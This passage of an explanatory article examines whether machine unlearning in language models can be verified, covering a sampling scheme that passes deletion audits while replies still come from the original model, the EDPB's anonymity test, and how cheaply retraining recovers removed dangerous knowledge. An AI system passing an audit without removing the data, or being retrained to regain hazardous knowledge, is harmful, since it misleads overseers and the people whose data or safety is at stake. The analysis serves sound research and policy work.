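If the original model gave every token of an answer a probability of 50% and the unlearned model gave each 0.5%, the gap in log-probability would be ln 100, or about 4.6, per token. An audit succeeds if the gaps are clearly larger for the data someone asked to delete than for the data the provider kept.

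When an unlearning method produces no clear gap, a training step called GapWiden pushes the gap on the deleted data toward at least 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less likely. Users could notice the resulting unnatural behavior, so a second step, GapVeil, hides it. The original model drafts each reply, and the system rejects any draft with a large gap, bans its words and tries again.

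Tiwary and colleagues tested this with eleven unlearning methods on Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. On the largest TOFU deletion task with the 8-billion-parameter model, the average audit score rose from 0.944 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect separation. On MUSE's news articles, it rose from 0.846 to 0.993, but the score for information the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.569 to 0.380.

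None of this proves that the information was deleted, because the mathematics describes only the sampling. Without the ban on words, the accepted replies follow the original model's probabilities, with the rejected replies left out. GapWiden trains the model on the same quantity that the audit measures, so a high score shows that the provider ran the training, but not that the information is gone. The replies still come from the original model, which retains everything, and the unlearned model is used only as a detector.

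The audit also needs both sets of weights, so a user has to trust the provider's calculation. Tiwary and colleagues warn against using the method with published weights, because the gap could reveal what someone had asked to delete.

Cryptography could let a provider prove, without publishing the weights, that it ran a stated procedure. But Tiwary and colleagues note that people can forge records of a model's training by reordering the data, and that tests for whether a text was in the training data are unreliable for language models. Even a sound proof that the provider ran the procedure would be useful only if a theorem showed what the procedure removes.

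When the protected knowledge is dangerous, the evidence for a guarantee may be dangerous too. *Deep Ignorance* published its models and filtering code but withheld its filtered pretraining data as a precaution. An outside auditor might therefore need confidential access to the data and the test questions, and the public would have to trust the auditor.

### What European regulators ask for

Regulators already have to judge claims about what a model can reveal, and they don't demand certainty. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the data protection authorities of the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. In 2024 Ireland's authority asked the board when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

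The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires an "insignificant" likelihood of anyone extracting personal data about the people in the training set from the model. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. According to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, this includes possible unintentional reuse or disclosure of the model.

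The burden of proof is on the developer, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. National authorities review the developer's documentation case by case. It can describe how the developer limited the personal data used in training and how well the model resists current attacks. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation.

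Feature ablation alone would probably not meet such a guarantee. Frikha and colleagues found near-zero leakage of email addresses, which would be good evidence that queries don't reveal them, at least for the prompts they tried. It would not show that the addresses can't be extracted, because ablation leaves them in the weights.

The EDPB's test covers several parts of a guarantee by specifying the secret, a realistic range of attackers and who checks the claim. But it sets no number for "insignificant", and HIPAA sets none for "very small" risk. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that the EU's AI Act sets no privacy threshold for memorized training data. A flexible standard lets regulators take new attacks into account, but a model that passes today could fail in a few years without any change to its weights. The EDPB's test also applies only to personal data, so it offers no standard for virology.

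### Cost of recovery as a standard

For dangerous knowledge, a developer could aim to make recovery require a lot of training instead of making it impossible. Researchers can compare methods by how much training recovery takes. Shilov and colleagues found that it took 50 steps after RMU and 350 after masking. Recovering knowledge cannot take more training than teaching it to a model that never had it, and masking roughly reached that limit.

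It also fits the threat, because dangerous knowledge is often partly public. If recovering it from a model is harder than getting it elsewhere, that model adds little to the danger, even if its weights still hold some of the information.

The *Deep Ignorance* team concedes that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more. Its attack used 34 processor-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed $4 an hour. The team expects good training text to cost more than the computing, since even WMDP's harmless proxies were expensive to assemble and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But the team says nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the success of retraining.

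For a model that stays on the provider's computers, a reasonable goal is to measure how much effort an attacker needs to recover the protected information, because the provider can replace the model if someone finds an easier attack.

The case is much weaker for published weights. The measured effort is only that of the easiest attack tried so far, so the true minimum may be lower. Only one person has to make that effort, because once they have retrained a model, they can share the new weights with everyone and use the same training text on the next model. Newer models may also need less text to learn a subject, which would lower even the upper limit on the effort needed.

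Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer who released them because the protected information was hard to recover would be predicting that it would stay hard to recover for as long as anyone kept a copy.
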